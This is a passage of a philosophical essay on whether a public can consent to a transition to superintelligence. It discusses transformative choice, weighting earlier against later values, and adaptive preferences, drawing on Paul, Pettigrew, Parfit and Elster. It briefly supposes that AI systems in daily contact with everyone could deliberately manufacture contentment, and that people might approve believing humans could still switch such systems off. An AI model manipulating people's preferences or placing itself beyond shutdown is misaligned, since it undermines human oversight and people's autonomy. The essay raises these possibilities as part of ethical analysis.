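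If the risk of catastrophe were 0.1 per cent, the known stakes would no longer settle whether to accept superintelligence. Life with it would only have to be somewhat better than life now to justify the risk, and people cannot tell whether it would be. This creates a difficulty for the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which requires both scientific consensus on safety and strong public buy-in. The more scientists reduce the risk, the less the public can base its decision on the danger of catastrophe. People would mainly have to judge what life would be like afterwards, which is the part of the transition they know least about.

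### Choosing in order to find out

Paul's solution is for people facing such a choice to decide "based on whether we want to discover who we'll become". A childless woman would ask whether she wants to find out what being a mother is like, good or bad, instead of trying to work out whether she would enjoy it. This is plainly sensible for small choices, such as when a traveller who has never eaten durian orders it for breakfast just to find out what it is like.

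According to Villiger, the proposal has won few supporters, and critics have raised several objections. If the unknown value of an experience can outweigh every other consideration, it could presumably outweigh the value of discovery too. It is also unclear what sort of value discovery has. If its value lies in how the new experience feels, the chooser cannot know it in advance any better than she knows the rest of the experience's value. If its value lies elsewhere, for instance in having a broader range of experiences, Paul needs to explain why it can justify a choice when she thinks other values that do not depend on feeling cannot.

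The chooser also cannot tell whether she will become someone who wishes she had never been curious, an objection Arvan reports in the International Encyclopedia of Ethics (2020). *Choosing to be changed* objects that a person who chooses only for the sake of discovery ignores moral reasons and her existing sense of who she is.

Choosing for the sake of discovery looks much worse when a public does it. The woman who accepts the bite gambles mainly with her own life, but a majority curious about superintelligence would gamble with everyone's, including the lives of children and of those who voted against it. *Is There a Right to Revelatory Autonomy?* examines the philosopher Akhlaghi's claim that people have a right to make such discoveries for themselves. It rejects his framing of this as a right, but agrees that interfering in other people's transformative choices is much harder to justify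 than we usually assume. With superintelligence, though, some interference is unavoidable, because building it imposes the change on people who wanted to stay as they were, and banning it stops curious people from finding out what it would be like.

A lasting ban might also transform people, since they could still be using other AI systems. According to the International Encyclopedia of Ethics, Capps argues that choosing among several transformative options, such as college, the army or a job abroad, has downsides that the chooser cannot know. Curiosity does not help her decide, since she would discover something whichever she chose. The 50 for life without superintelligence may therefore also be a guess, even though it looks secure.

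### Whether a public has anything to experience

Villiger lists work that applies Paul's idea to religion, education, psychology and medicine, including a dispute over whether patients can give informed consent to psychedelic therapy. His list does not include political decisions or AI. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry mentions politics, but mainly as an activity that might transform those who take part in it, for example by holding office.

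Sebo and Paul apply the argument to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to use evidence to do as much good as possible. They argue that a person cannot predict the value of an outcome from good evidence when her own experience is part of that outcome.

If a public is not conscious, there is nothing it is like to be that public before or after the transition, so Paul's argument cannot apply to the public as a single chooser. Similarly, a company deciding on a merger may consider profits and staff, but it does not have to consider how being merged will feel.

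Members of the public do have experiences, however, and each of them would face the gap that Paul describes when voting. Adding up their votes would not close it. Everyone lacks the same evidence about life with superintelligence, so many people could easily be wrong in the same direction, rather than in unrelated ways that might largely cancel out. Even a majority of 80 per cent would not show that people knew what they were agreeing to.

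Citizens also vote on more than how their own lives would feel. The International Encyclopedia of Ethics cites Campbell's argument that people usually base even big personal decisions on their values, and a study by Reuter and Messerli indicating that what an outcome would be like plays only a minor part in people's decisions. If that is true of personal decisions, it is probably at least as true of political ones. A citizen may oppose superintelligence because it would concentrate power in a few companies, and she can judge that without imagining daily life after the transition.

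Even so, people could not know in advance some of what matters most to them. Many would want to know, before giving their support, whether work and friendship would still feel worthwhile once machines did everything better, but that depends on what it would be like to live that way.

The argument is therefore much weaker for a public, but that does not make the choice easy. Chang (2015), in *Transformative Choices*, holds that experiences nobody can know in advance are very rare, and that events can transform people without any special feeling causing the change. She suggests that when Apple fired Steve Jobs, the event itself arguably changed him, not how it felt. A public could change in a similar way, through new institutions and new members.

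Dougherty and colleagues trace the difficulty of life-changing choices to more familiar problems, including thin or conflicting evidence and preferences that will change. A public has both problems, whether or not it can experience anything. Better evidence would help with the first. But even with a perfect forecast, people could not fill in the values in the table until they chose between the earlier public's standards and the later public's.

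## Which values should decide when the old and the new disagree?

Suppose the transition would lead people to rank comfort above self-government, and that it would be worse than the status quo by their old ranking but better by their new one. They need a rule for deciding which ranking should count. Philosophers have proposed several, mostly for decisions about marriage, pensions and children.

### The Russian who disowned his later self

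Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, imagines a nineteenth-century Russian socialist who will inherit vast estates in several years. He means to give the land to the peasants but knows that his ideals may fade. He therefore signs a document that will give the land away automatically, and which can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise never to consent, even if he later asks her to. If he loses his ideals, he tells her, she should think that he has ceased to exist and that the man asking is only his later self. In middle age he becomes cynical and asks her to revoke the document. Parfit thinks she might well feel still bound by her promise, because the young man who could have released her is gone.

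The older Russian is of sound mind and has simply stopped caring about the peasants. This makes his case different from that of a smoker who makes a friend promise never to give him cigarettes. The friend can ignore the smoker's later begging because addiction clouds judgement. Parfit's explanation relies on a view of persons that he illustrates with nations. It may have been unclear whether the same nation survived the Norman Conquest, but once historians know how far the people and the political system continued, there is nothing left to find out. Memory, character and intention connect a person to his past in a similar way. Where these connections are weak, Parfit thinks it natural to speak of an earlier self and a later one.

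The best argument for letting the old values decide is that the new ones would exist only because of the change, so using them to justify it would be somewhat circular. People also regard their ideals as binding even when it would be convenient to drop them. A citizen who believes that humans should govern themselves probably thinks this applies even to a future in which nobody minds being governed by machines, and she may consider that future the worst of all.

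Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, argues against Parfit from Parfit's own principles. Parfit holds that nobody can bind another person by a promise, so if the middle-aged landowner really is another self, the young man had no right to give away the older man's land. Beck adds that twenty years will have changed the wife too, so perhaps she is no longer bound either. And if the husband's change of self amounts to a death, she is now his widow, while the document requires the consent of his wife. The points about the marriage are mostly comic, but the one about the land is serious. Parfit himself says that most of us think our commitments do not bind our children, and the later public would consist largely of other people's children.

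Beck's objection is weaker against an earlier public that refuses the transition than against the Russian. The Russian's ideals may fade whatever he does, but the later public's new values arise only if the transition goes ahead, so a refusal overrules nobody who holds them. It does constrain the refusers' descendants, but they would grow up under the prohibition and might well share their parents' outlook. The objection is stronger against an irreversible "yes", because that commits people who took no part in the decision to a world they cannot leave.

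Parfit's story is also persuasive partly because the young man is generous. Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, discusses Fernando, who can irrevocably commit a tenth of his pension to effective charities. He wants to do so now, but he knows that once he retires he will prefer to spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. Burri then invents Fernanda, who wants the portraits now and will want to give to charity later. If the old values always decide, Fernando should commit the money to charity and Fernanda should commit hers to portraits, though few people would admire her choice. A society of slave owners that foresaw its grandchildren's horror at slavery could have used the same argument to justify restricting their choices.

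### Judging by the values people end up with

The people who live with a decision have a strong claim to judge it, and they know what living with it is like. In *Dementia, decision-making, and changing selves*, the philosopher Pettigrew (2023) defends later values in a hard case. A vegetarian might write a living will asking that, if she develops dementia, her carers never serve her meat, even if she comes to ask for it. Pettigrew asks why the earlier self should have this power over the later one. He regards a person as a series of selves, none more real than the others. He grants that dementia makes beliefs less reliable, so carers may help her see what her choices would lead to. But he finds it much less plausible that her desires have become less legitimate, and he thinks carers should be very slow to impose different ones.

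The later public would have a better claim to decide than Pettigrew's patient. Unless someone had deceived its members, their beliefs about life with superintelligence would be more accurate than the earlier public's.

A well-known test for public policy also relies on later judgement. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularised "nudges", ways of presenting a choice that steer people without removing options, such as listing healthy dishes first on a menu. Nudges are meant to leave people better off "as judged by themselves". *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (Sunstein, 2017) describes Jonathan, who liked talking on the phone while driving until vivid warnings put him off. Now he can't imagine why anyone would do it. He didn't want to stop before the warnings, but few people would object to them for that reason.

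The test gives a stranger result in a case from Pettigrew (2022), *Nudging for changing selves*. A man prefers to stay childless, and the government nudges him into adopting. He bonds with the child and is glad, so the nudge passes. But the government knew that it would change what he wanted, and it used that change as its excuse instead of helping him get what he wanted at the time. This is a version of what the philosopher Elizabeth Harman calls "I'll be glad I did it" reasoning. Jonathan's warnings at least appealed to something he presumably already cared about, staying alive. Sunstein admits to some discomfort here and recalls the end of Orwell's *1984*, where the broken hero loves Big Brother.

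An obvious fix is to require approval both before and after the change. Pettigrew rejects this too, with a case that should worry anyone who would accept two favourable votes on superintelligence as enough. Another childless man scores the two lives open to him as follows.

| When he judges | Life as a parent | Life without children |
|---|---|---|
| Before deciding | 128 | 120 |
| After adopting | 12 | 8 |
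| After staying childless | 128 | 120 |

Pettigrew discusses a man who prefers parenthood both before and after he adopts. Once he is a parent, though, both that life and a childless one lose most of their value to him. Pettigrew thinks he would do better to stay childless, with slight regret and a life he scores at 120, than to become a parent and score his life at 12. A public could be in the same position. Its members might vote for the transition and prefer it ever after, but this would show only which option they rank higher. They might still think far less of their lives than they would have without the transition.

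### A weighted average of old and new

Pettigrew's own solution is to combine the scores. He compares a person to a university department in which the headship rotates. The current head may favour her own projects somewhat, but she decides on behalf of everyone. Each self has a score for each possible history of the world, including the parts before and after that self exists. The person evaluates a history by taking a weighted sum of the scores from all the selves she would have in it.

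Suppose the man in the table gives his present self three times the weight of his future self. Adopting then scores ¾ × 128 + ¼ × 12 = 99, which is less than 120, so he should not adopt. The man the government nudged scores parenthood at 8 beforehand and 128 afterwards, and childlessness at 12 both times. With the same weights, adopting scores ¾ × 8 + ¼ × 128 = 38, which is more than 12. Pettigrew concludes that he should adopt and that the nudge was legitimate after all. Many readers will resist that conclusion, because it means that a large enough gain in later contentment can outweigh a person's present wishes. A superintelligence that made people ecstatic would score very high on the same calculation.

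The same method gives a simple sum for a public, again with invented figures. Staying without superintelligence scores 7 by the old values. Going ahead scores 4 by the old values and 9 by the new. If the old values have weight w and the new ones have the rest, going ahead scores:

4w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 5w

Staying scores 7 whatever the weight w is, because people who stay keep their values. Going ahead scores 9 − 5w, which is higher than 7 only if w is below 0.4.

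This sum has the same form as an example in Pettigrew (2018), *Choosing for Changing Selves*. Aneri is choosing between conservation work, which scores 5 by her present values, and the police, which scores 3 now but would score 10 once the job had taught her to value conformity. If her present self has weight α, the police scores 3α + 10(1 − α), and she should join if α is below 5/7. Pettigrew simplifies by ignoring her past selves and using the same weights in both histories. The sum for the public makes the same simplifications and also assumes that everyone knows which values will emerge. When people are unsure, Pettigrew has them compare expected values using their current probabilities.

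His method judges each history only by the values people hold within it. As a police officer, Aneri would score conservation work at only 1, but this score is left out because she never acquires a police officer's values in the history where she works in conservation. For the same reason, the later public's opinion of life without superintelligence does not count. If it did, and the later public scored that life at 2, the score for staying would fall to 7w + 2(1 − w), and going ahead would score higher whenever w was below 0.7. Leaving that opinion out seems right. People who have come to love a new world may pity those who never had it, but that is no reason to mark down a life that the people living it were content with.

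### How the sum can flip

Scores for how much people value something can be put on different scales, just as temperatures can be given in Celsius or Fahrenheit. If the later public doubled all its scores, its rankings and choices would stay the same, even under risk. So its votes and behaviour can't show whether its 9 equals the earlier public's 9. The table shows what happens under a different conversion between the two scales.

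| Later public's score for going ahead, on the earlier public's scale | Going ahead scores | Going ahead wins if |
|---|---|---|
| 9, as first supposed | 9 − 5w | w is below 0.4 |
| 4.5 (halved) | 4.5 − 0.5w | Never |
| 18 (doubled) | 18 − 14w | w is below about 0.79 |

If the old values have a weight of 0.3, going ahead wins 7.5 to 7 in the first row and loses 4.35 to 7 in the second, even though each person's preferences are the same in both rows.

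Pettigrew insists that all the selves' scores must be on one scale, and he devotes a chapter to how people might achieve this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, L. A. Paul doubts that such comparisons make sense even within one life, and research on how people with disabilities judge their own welfare suggests that the comparisons are difficult. An experience that both publics found equally bad, such as a day of severe toothache, might provide a common unit if people in the later public still got toothaches.

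The number of people counted can change the result just as easily. Suppose each generation gets equal weight, and every later generation scores the new world at 9. With one later generation, the old values get half the weight, and going ahead loses 6.5 to 7. With two, they get a third, and going ahead wins about 7.3 to 7. With ten, going ahead would win even if the people alive today scored it at 0. In this example, the seemingly fair rule of equal weight gives the decision to people who do not exist yet and whose values depend on what the living decide.

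The question is harder if the transition also changes how many people there are. In a footnote, Pettigrew says that his weights always sum to 1, which is harmless when every history contains the same number of selves. When the numbers differ, he calls the assumption "possibly implausible", for the same reason that average utilitarianism is, the view that the best outcome is the one with the highest average welfare. Suppose that if people stay, two generations of equal size each score life at 7. If they go ahead, the first generation scores it at 4, and the next, which is twice as large, scores it at 6. The average is 7 for staying and about 5.3 for going ahead, but the total is 14 for staying and 16 for going ahead. Adding the scores instead of averaging them can therefore favor going ahead just because the later generation is large, even if both generations score life lower than they would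 have if people had stayed.

### Who sets the weights

According to Pettigrew, a person should normally give every self some weight, but she owes none to a self whose values are morally abhorrent. She may owe more to future selves whom the decision affects most, and to past selves whose sacrifices benefit her. She can give less to selves she finds alien. These considerations conflict when applied to a public. The later public would feel the effects longest, but the earlier public built the society that the transition would remake, and it might find the later public's values very alien.

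Burri objects that the formal part of the theory requires only that the weights sum to one, so it can't advise Fernando until he has chosen the weights, which is what he is unsure about. Pettigrew's further considerations favour giving to charity, because Fernando is closer to his present self, but the same reasoning implies that Fernanda should buy her portraits. Burri still recommends the book, arguing that no work in decision theory can do much better.

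The two publics may also set the weights differently, which brings the original disagreement back. Suppose each gives its own values three quarters of the weight. The earlier public then scores going ahead at 9 − 3.75 = 5.25 and refuses, while the later public scores it at 9 − 1.25 = 7.75 and approves. Pettigrew compares choosing for one's other selves to choosing for other people, and adds that the chooser need not adopt the weights the others would have used. But he sets a stricter condition for a government that wants to nudge someone into a life-changing choice, requiring the weighted scores to favour the choice both before and after. By that standard, the builders of superintelligence could not go ahead on these figures.

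Most people have never thought about how much weight their future selves deserve, and presumably no public has. Pettigrew considers whether a government may nudge the aims of people who haven't decided. He objects because a government has so much power over its citizens, and he compares such nudges to compulsory party propaganda in schools. Outside influence alone would not be enough for him to object, since families and friends shape everybody's aims. He allows an exception if there is strong evidence that people would have set their weights in favour of the nudge, but says such evidence is hard to get. The builders of superintelligence could have at least as much power as a government, and they would need evidence about a choice that nobody has ever made.

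### Future selves and other people

Paul also objects, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that Pettigrew treats a person's future selves as third parties. A woman deciding whether to have a child wants to know whether she could live that life as her own, and she cannot learn that by adding up scores from several selves. Pettigrew's comparison with a head of department is open to this objection because the head's colleagues really are other people.

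The objection is much weaker when a public is choosing. Someone born twenty years after the transition is a third party to today's voters. Societies weigh the interests of different people all the time, and the method that Pettigrew borrows for individuals comes from the study of how groups should choose. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), a post on the blog Open for Debate, he says that whole societies face the same problem when they try to shape the far future. Paul's point still applies to voters who will live through the transition. A woman of forty may well belong to both the public that chooses and the public that later judges the choice, and she can reasonably ask whether she would recognise herself in the seventy-year-old who approves of it.

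However, treating later people as third parties creates a different difficulty. A person can sensibly accept ten bad years for thirty good ones because she will be there to enjoy them. If the bad years fall on people alive now and the good ones on their grandchildren, some people bear a loss so that others benefit, and an average does not show this. So as new people make up more of the later public, Pettigrew's comparison with a group fits better, but a favourable average can justify less.

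Many of these later people would exist only if the transition went ahead, because a lasting prohibition would lead to different meetings, marriages and births. Under a prohibition, those who would have grown up loving superintelligence would never exist, so they could not complain that nobody had consulted them. Philosophers disagree about whether it is good to bring happy people into existence, but few think the living owe it to possible people to create them. The earlier public therefore has a reason to give future admirers of superintelligence less weight than their numbers suggest. If the transition happens anyway, those people will exist, and discounting them would be much harder to justify.

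### When people would be happy either way

Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, argue that for some life-changing decisions, people's own judgements do not pick out one right answer, because people might be happy with either choice. Sunstein had earlier argued that in some simple cases, people will think themselves better off whichever way others steer them. In one case, a woman whose default health plan is cheap but limited prefers that plan, but she would prefer an expensive, comprehensive one if that were her default. In another, a man unsure about an operation follows his doctor's advice to have it, but he would also have followed advice not to.

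The figures above describe a public in this condition. People who stay score their lives at 7 and people in the new world score theirs at 9, and each group may prefer what it has. If their judgements are the only authority, nothing can settle the disagreement. A weight of 0.3 or 0.5 would settle it, but choosing the weight amounts to choosing which group prevails. Paul and Sunstein acknowledge this, which is the great merit of their position.

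If neither set of values can decide, the decision falls to whoever controls the default, and with superintelligence that is likely to be the companies building it. Sunstein thinks we cannot avoid "at least some kind of welfarist analysis", which means comparing how well people fare. Paul and Sunstein agree that this may resolve the tie, despite serious questions about whether the outcomes can be measured on a common scale. For a health plan, an analyst could look at untreated illness and unpaid bills. For the transition to superintelligence, the publics before and after it would probably agree that early death and severe pain are bad, so a large difference in either could settle the matter. Comparing comfort with self-government could not, because the two publics disagree about how much each is worth.

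The test still has some use when several outcomes pass it. In Sunstein's example, Gretchen enjoys high-calorie lunches until her employer puts the salads where she sees them first, and then she enjoys salad. If she had disliked the salad, the new layout would have failed the test. Likewise, a transition that people went on to hate would fail, even if many other possible futures passed. This rules out some outcomes that builders might otherwise defend by claiming that people are too foolish to see the benefit.

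### What people would want if they knew more

The rules so far rely more or less on people's actual values. Another approach is to ask what people would want if they knew more and had reflected longer. In Pettigrew's reading of Thaler and Sunstein's test, the person who judges the nudge has all the relevant evidence, unlimited time and computing power, and none of her usual biases.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a far more ambitious version in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He wanted a superintelligence to work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished to be and had grown up further together, and then to act on those wishes where they converge.

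Idealised judgement is attractive here because it favours neither public for coming first or last. It would correct the earlier public's ignorance and any complacency in the later one. If both publics would reach the same verdict once fully informed, they disagreed only about facts, and each could accept the verdict as its own.

The main reason to doubt that reflection would bring the old and new values into agreement is that it can end in different places depending on the path it takes, as the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in *On the Limits of Idealized Values* (2021). The order in which someone hears two arguments might affect which one persuades her. A woman who thinks about self-government for fifty years among people who practise it might come to prize it above almost everything. If she had spent those years thinking about it with superintelligent advisers, she might have let it go.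 She could know the same facts in both cases and make no mistake in either. Somebody then has to choose which path counts, and a path that starts from the old values may well end somewhere different from one that starts from the new.

Yudkowsky used the word "spread" for how unpredictable an extrapolation of people's wishes becomes, and he wanted the system to act only where their idealised wishes agree. That restriction would stop it from imposing one arbitrary result on everybody. It would also leave the system with no answer to questions on which reflective people disagree, and whether to live with superintelligence may be one of them.

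Even removing mistakes requires a choice of values. Pettigrew imagines someone who pays £140 a month into a pension and could pay £200. Whether a perfectly rational version of this person would pay more depends on whether caring little about one's old age is an error or just a preference. Experts disagree about that, and about how much caution about risk is rational. An analyst who treats strong caution about superintelligence as a bias would remove it and might find that the public, properly understood, is in favour, while an analyst who considers it reasonable would keep it and might find the public against. Pettigrew thinks one should nearly always use the person's own idea of rationality, but he points out that the choice the person is making might change that idea.

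Yudkowsky's proposal could not guide the public before the transition, because only a superintelligence could carry out the extrapolation. Until one exists, people can only guess what their idealised selves would say, and those keenest to build it would have an obvious motive to guess in its favour.

Consent is something a person does, so even a correct guess about what people would agree to is not consent. If a patient refuses an operation but would agree if she understood the statistics better, the surgeon may explain them again, but he may not operate. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made the general point in 1973 that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all". If people would agree to a proposal under ideal conditions, that is a reason to think it is good and to try to persuade them of it, but it does not give anyone permission to go ahead.

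Doctors act on what an unconscious patient would have wanted because she cannot answer and waiting might kill her. People not yet born are in a similar position, and a careful guess at what they would accept may be the most anyone can offer them. But today's public can answer for itself. A version of that public with complete knowledge and unlimited powers of reasoning would also have very little in common with any actual voter. Parfit's Russian would not let even his middle-aged self speak for him, though that man would have shared some of his memories.

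## When does later approval show learning, and when only adaptation?

Later approval of the transition is useful evidence if people learned something by living through it. If they only got used to the new society, they would probably have approved of a much worse one too.

Attempts to tell learning from adaptation usually start from the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. In *Sour grapes – utilitarianism and the genesis of wants*, the social theorist Jon Elster (1982) uses the fable to criticize utilitarians, who judge policies by how well they satisfy people's wants. A utilitarian would see no harm in keeping the grapes from a fox who doesn't want them. But the fox thinks they are sour only because he believes he cannot have them, so his preference is a poor reason for keeping them from him. Elster calls such a preference adaptive. After a transition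 to superintelligence, the public might similarly look down on life without it because that life is no longer available.

Regret can mislead too. Elster describes someone who prefers London while living in Paris and Paris while living in London, and he calls such preferences counteradaptive. If the later public longed for the old world mainly because it was gone, its disapproval would be weak evidence that the transition was a mistake.

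### The labourer who moves to the city

Elster borrows a case from the economist Amartya Sen. A farm labourer earns less than he would in a factory but prefers the countryside, perhaps because he is his own master there. On the standard view, moving him to the city would lower his welfare. Sen objects that people's preferences about where to live mostly come from past experience, so a labourer who is reluctant at first may not always dislike the city. On Elster's reading, Sen's argument seems to justify the move if the labourer would prefer the city once he lived there.

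Elster thinks the answer depends on whether the labourer would come to prefer the city because he had learned what it offers or because he had resigned himself to it. We could tell which by sending him back to the farm. If he had learned something, he would still prefer the city, at least until he learned more, but if he had resigned himself, he would go back to preferring the farm. Elster admits that this return test is imperfect. Some addicts go on wanting a drug after the supply has stopped, although addiction is not learning, and people can also lose preferences that they acquired by learning.

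Utilitarians can deal with learning by giving more weight to people who know both ways of life. Elster thinks good social choices require such informed preferences, and that a society could obtain them by letting people try alternatives without committing to them. But he thinks people who spent every other year of their childhood in the countryside would be better informed when choosing between town and country but would have less character.

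Resignation is a much bigger problem. If the labourer would come to prefer wherever he lived, his later preferences would justify moving him to the city and then moving him back to the farm. Planners could then ignore preferences altogether, which Elster regards as the breakdown of a theory that was supposed to be based on them. Builders of superintelligence who relied only on later approval would have the same problem.

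### Other reasons why people want what they have

People sometimes restrict their own options on purpose, which Elster calls precommitment. Some couples marry so that they cannot leave each other on a whim. Their wish to stay together led to the restriction, whereas an adaptive preference results from one. But the restriction can then help keep that wish alive. Other couples therefore refuse to marry, because they want to be certain that they stay together out of love. A public that chose an irreversible transition would be like the married couple. Thirty years later, it would be hard to tell whether people still wanted superintelligence for their original reasons or only because they could not reverse the transition.

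Adaptation happens within a person and doesn't require manipulation by others. Drawing on the historian Paul Veyne's study of classical antiquity, Elster argues that rulers could not deliberately make their subjects contented. In his account, subjects come to admire their rulers because constant frustration would be unbearable. Their contentment benefits the rulers, but that benefit does not explain it. A contented later public would therefore not prove that anyone had manipulated it, although AI systems that talked to everybody every day might be able to produce contentment deliberately.

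People can also change their own wants on purpose, as the Stoics and Buddhists recommend. Elster calls this character planning and thinks it can make people happier without making them less autonomous. It usually works by raising the value people place on what they have, whereas adaptation usually lowers the value they place on what they cannot have. For example, a man in an imperfect marriage may learn to appreciate his wife's good points, or he may dwell on the faults of the women who rejected him. Adaptation also tends to go too far and leave people meeker than their circumstances require. On this account, a later public that had openly debated how to live well without paid work, and had taught itself to enjoy leisure, would deserve more trust than one that had only come to look down on jobs.

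Wishful thinking changes what people believe rather than what they want. A man who misses a promotion may tell himself that his superiors fear his ability, which is wishful thinking, or that the top job is not worth having, which is sour grapes. The fable itself is ambiguous, because in the French version the fox decides that the grapes are too green, which is a mistake about the grapes rather than a change in his tastes. The difference matters for the later public, since people who approved of superintelligence because they wrongly believed that humans could still switch it off would presumably approve less once they learned otherwise.

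### Whether Britain should have industrialised

Elster applies the idea to a whole society by asking whether the Industrial Revolution in Britain was a good thing. Historians debating this compare wages, illness, death rates and employment between 1750 and 1850. If the question is about welfare, he says, they should also ask what people wanted, because wants may have risen faster than the means of satisfying them.

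Elster imagines three societies. Britain has not industrialised in x, but it has in y. In z, industrialisation brings larger benefits than in y, or brings them to more people. The people in x have utility functions u, which represent how much each person values each society. Industrialisation gives people a different set, v. Elster uses no numbers, but the invented totals below fit his assumptions.

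| Society | Total utility by pre-industrial wants (u) | Total utility by industrial wants (v) |
|---|---|---|
| x: before industrialisation | 10 | 2 |
| y: industrialised | 7 | 6 |
| z: industrialised, with more or wider benefits | 8 | 9 |

People in x already have the best of the three societies by their own standards. Once Britain industrialises, people want z, which they do not have, and would hate to go back to x. Satisfaction has also fallen from 10 to 6. Elster imagines them saying, "We were happier before we got these fancy new things", while admitting that they would now be miserable without them.

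An ordinal utilitarian considers only how each person ranks the options and does not compare how strongly different people want things. Society should choose x over y according to the pre-industrial rankings, but y over x according to the industrial ones. Elster thinks an ordinal utilitarian therefore cannot recommend either.

A cardinal utilitarian assumes that satisfaction can be measured and added up across people. She compares the total satisfaction of people with pre-industrial wants living in x, which is 10, with that of people with industrial wants living in y, which is 6, and concludes that Britain should not have industrialised. Pettigrew's weighted average of old and new values gives the same answer. Industrialising scores 7 by the old wants and 6 by the new ones, so its average cannot exceed 7 whatever the weights, while staying pre-industrial scores 10.

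Elster finds this conclusion unacceptable. In his example, people in x were content because they had adapted to their narrow possibilities. Industrialisation released them from this adaptation, which made them frustrated but also made their wants more autonomous. He denies that even the smallest loss of welfare always outweighs the largest gain in autonomy, because if it did, society could solve its problems by handing out tranquillisers. He quotes Friedrich Engels, who thought pre-industrial life cosy and romantic but "not worthy of human beings".

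This shows at most that autonomy sometimes outweighs welfare. Elster doesn't say how much welfare a gain in autonomy is worth. He also concedes that he cannot define an autonomous want and can only list ways people come to have non-autonomous ones. He doesn't think that wanting ever more goods is always liberating. Beyond some point, in his view, it becomes more like addiction, though he denies that early industrialisation reached that point.

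Elster leaves readers to assess another gap in the argument. People in y might be frustrated because they expect too much, not because they want more. A classic study of American soldiers found that men with better chances of promotion were more frustrated with the promotion system. Frequent promotions may have inflated their hopes, or let them stop pretending that they did not care. A utilitarian could dismiss frustration caused by irrational hopes, but not frustration caused by new wants. The two are hard to separate, because people who badly want something tend to believe they will get it, and believing it makes them want it more.

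In Elster's account, industrialisation left people less satisfied but more autonomous. Superintelligence might do the reverse, leaving people very satisfied because they had stopped wanting anything it did not provide. A cardinal utilitarian would then recommend the transition, while Elster's reasoning would count against it. His reasoning also casts doubt on the judgement of people today, who may accept ageing and dull work partly because they have never had an alternative. If superintelligence offered one, the later public might regard that acceptance much as Engels regarded village life, and might be right to do so.

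### Testing for adaptation when nobody can go back

People can use the return test only if they can go back to the earlier conditions. A town that had let AI systems run its schools could hand the schools back to teachers for several years and then ask parents again. After an irreversible transition, nobody could recreate a world without superintelligence to find out whether the old preferences would come back. Spending a year in a village without AI would not fully recreate that world, because a volunteer would still know that everyone else had AI and that she would be going home to it.

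Elster tentatively proposes another test, which does not require anyone to go back. When people's options change, a preference may weaken into indifference, and indifference may sharpen into a preference, but a strict preference for one option over another should not reverse. The fox who can't reach the grapes may stop wanting them, but if he preferred raspberries to strawberries, he has no reason to start preferring strawberries.

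Elster's main example is a free man who would rather be a civilian than a prisoner in a concentration camp, and would rather be a prisoner than a guard. Once inside the camp, he would most like to be a guard and least like to be a prisoner, so his ranking of the two has reversed. If he had become indifferent between freedom and prison but still preferred both to being a guard, Elster would see that as Stoic self-mastery. In a milder case, the labourer who has moved to the city now prefers the mechanised kinds of farming he used to like least.

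Taken literally, this test rules out too much. If people strictly preferred life without superintelligence before the transition and strictly preferred life with it afterward, they would automatically fail the test, even if they had changed their minds on excellent evidence. Elster wants learned preferences to guide social choice, so it would be odd to apply the test to options that people have learned about during the transition. It works better on pairs of old options that people learn little about during the transition.

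Researchers could record how people rank such pairs before any transition and ask the same people again afterwards. They might ask whether people would rather live under a quarrelsome elected parliament or a kind and competent dictator. Suppose, with invented figures, that 8 per cent of people reverse their answer in an ordinary decade, but 35 per cent do so in the decade after the transition, nearly all of them switching to the dictator. If those who switched to the dictator also approved of superintelligent systems running the country, we could reasonably suspect that they had adapted.

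A change in people's answers about dictators would only suggest adaptation, since living under capable machines might teach them something relevant, for instance that they had underrated competence. Stable answers would not rule out adaptation either, because people could adapt to superintelligence and leave their other rankings alone. The test also works only for people who gave answers before the transition. Those born afterwards have no earlier ranking to compare, and eventually they will be the whole public.

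According to Elster, if someone wants to do something and knows she is free not to do it, her want cannot come from a lack of alternatives. If some regions stayed free of superintelligence and anyone could move there, approval from people who chose not to move would therefore count for more than approval from people with nowhere else to go. Approval of the transition would also be more credible from a later public that wanted many things it could not have, because its wants would not simply follow its options.

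Elster distrusts unanimous agreement for a similar reason. He cites psychological evidence that people who disagree with a group often conform just to avoid the discomfort, without anyone forcing them. Since preferences do not always show how people formed them, he concludes that "ethics needs history".

### Disbelieving people who say they are content

These tests give reasons to doubt what people say, and people have often misjudged minorities by doubting them. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes, in *Precis of The Minority Body*, argues that physical disability does not by itself make a person's life better or worse. When disabled people say they value being disabled, critics often dismiss this as an adaptive preference. Barnes replies that the critics usually have no good grounds for doing so. She regards this tendency as a testimonial injustice, which means believing someone less than one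 should because of prejudice.

The book review *Elizabeth Barnes, The Minority Body* (2018) explains that Barnes rejects Elster's account because few of anyone's preferences would meet its conditions. She spends longer on the view of Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum that a preference is adaptive if it changed because the person's options were limited and it now favours something worse. Barnes answers that everybody's body limits their options. Men cannot give birth, for example, but nobody concludes that men who are happy to be men have merely adapted. A critic who singles out disabled people has to assume that disability is worse, which is the point in dispute.

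The same objection applies to anyone who calls the later public's contentment adaptive. A critic who says that people have settled for life under superintelligence presumably already thinks that life is worse. Otherwise she would have no more reason to doubt them than to doubt people who are glad to have electricity.

Marsh (2019), in *What's Wrong with “You Say You're Happy, but ... ” Reasoning?*, accepts part of Barnes's argument. A woman deaf from birth knows better than a hearing stranger whether she values being deaf. But if she says she would have been no better off with hearing, she is comparing her life with one she has never had. Marsh would give her comparison more weight if she had once been able to hear. Similarly, people who remembered life before superintelligence would be better able to compare life before and after it than people born afterwards.

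Marsh also points out that disabled people disagree. One writer whose bones break easily says she hates her disability but not her life. He cites research suggesting that disability acquired later in life quite often lastingly lowers well-being, even after people adapt. This is mildly encouraging for anyone who hopes to learn from later approval, because contentment would reveal nothing if people adapted completely to everything. If some losses go on hurting for years, contentment is at least some evidence that people have not suffered a loss of that sort.

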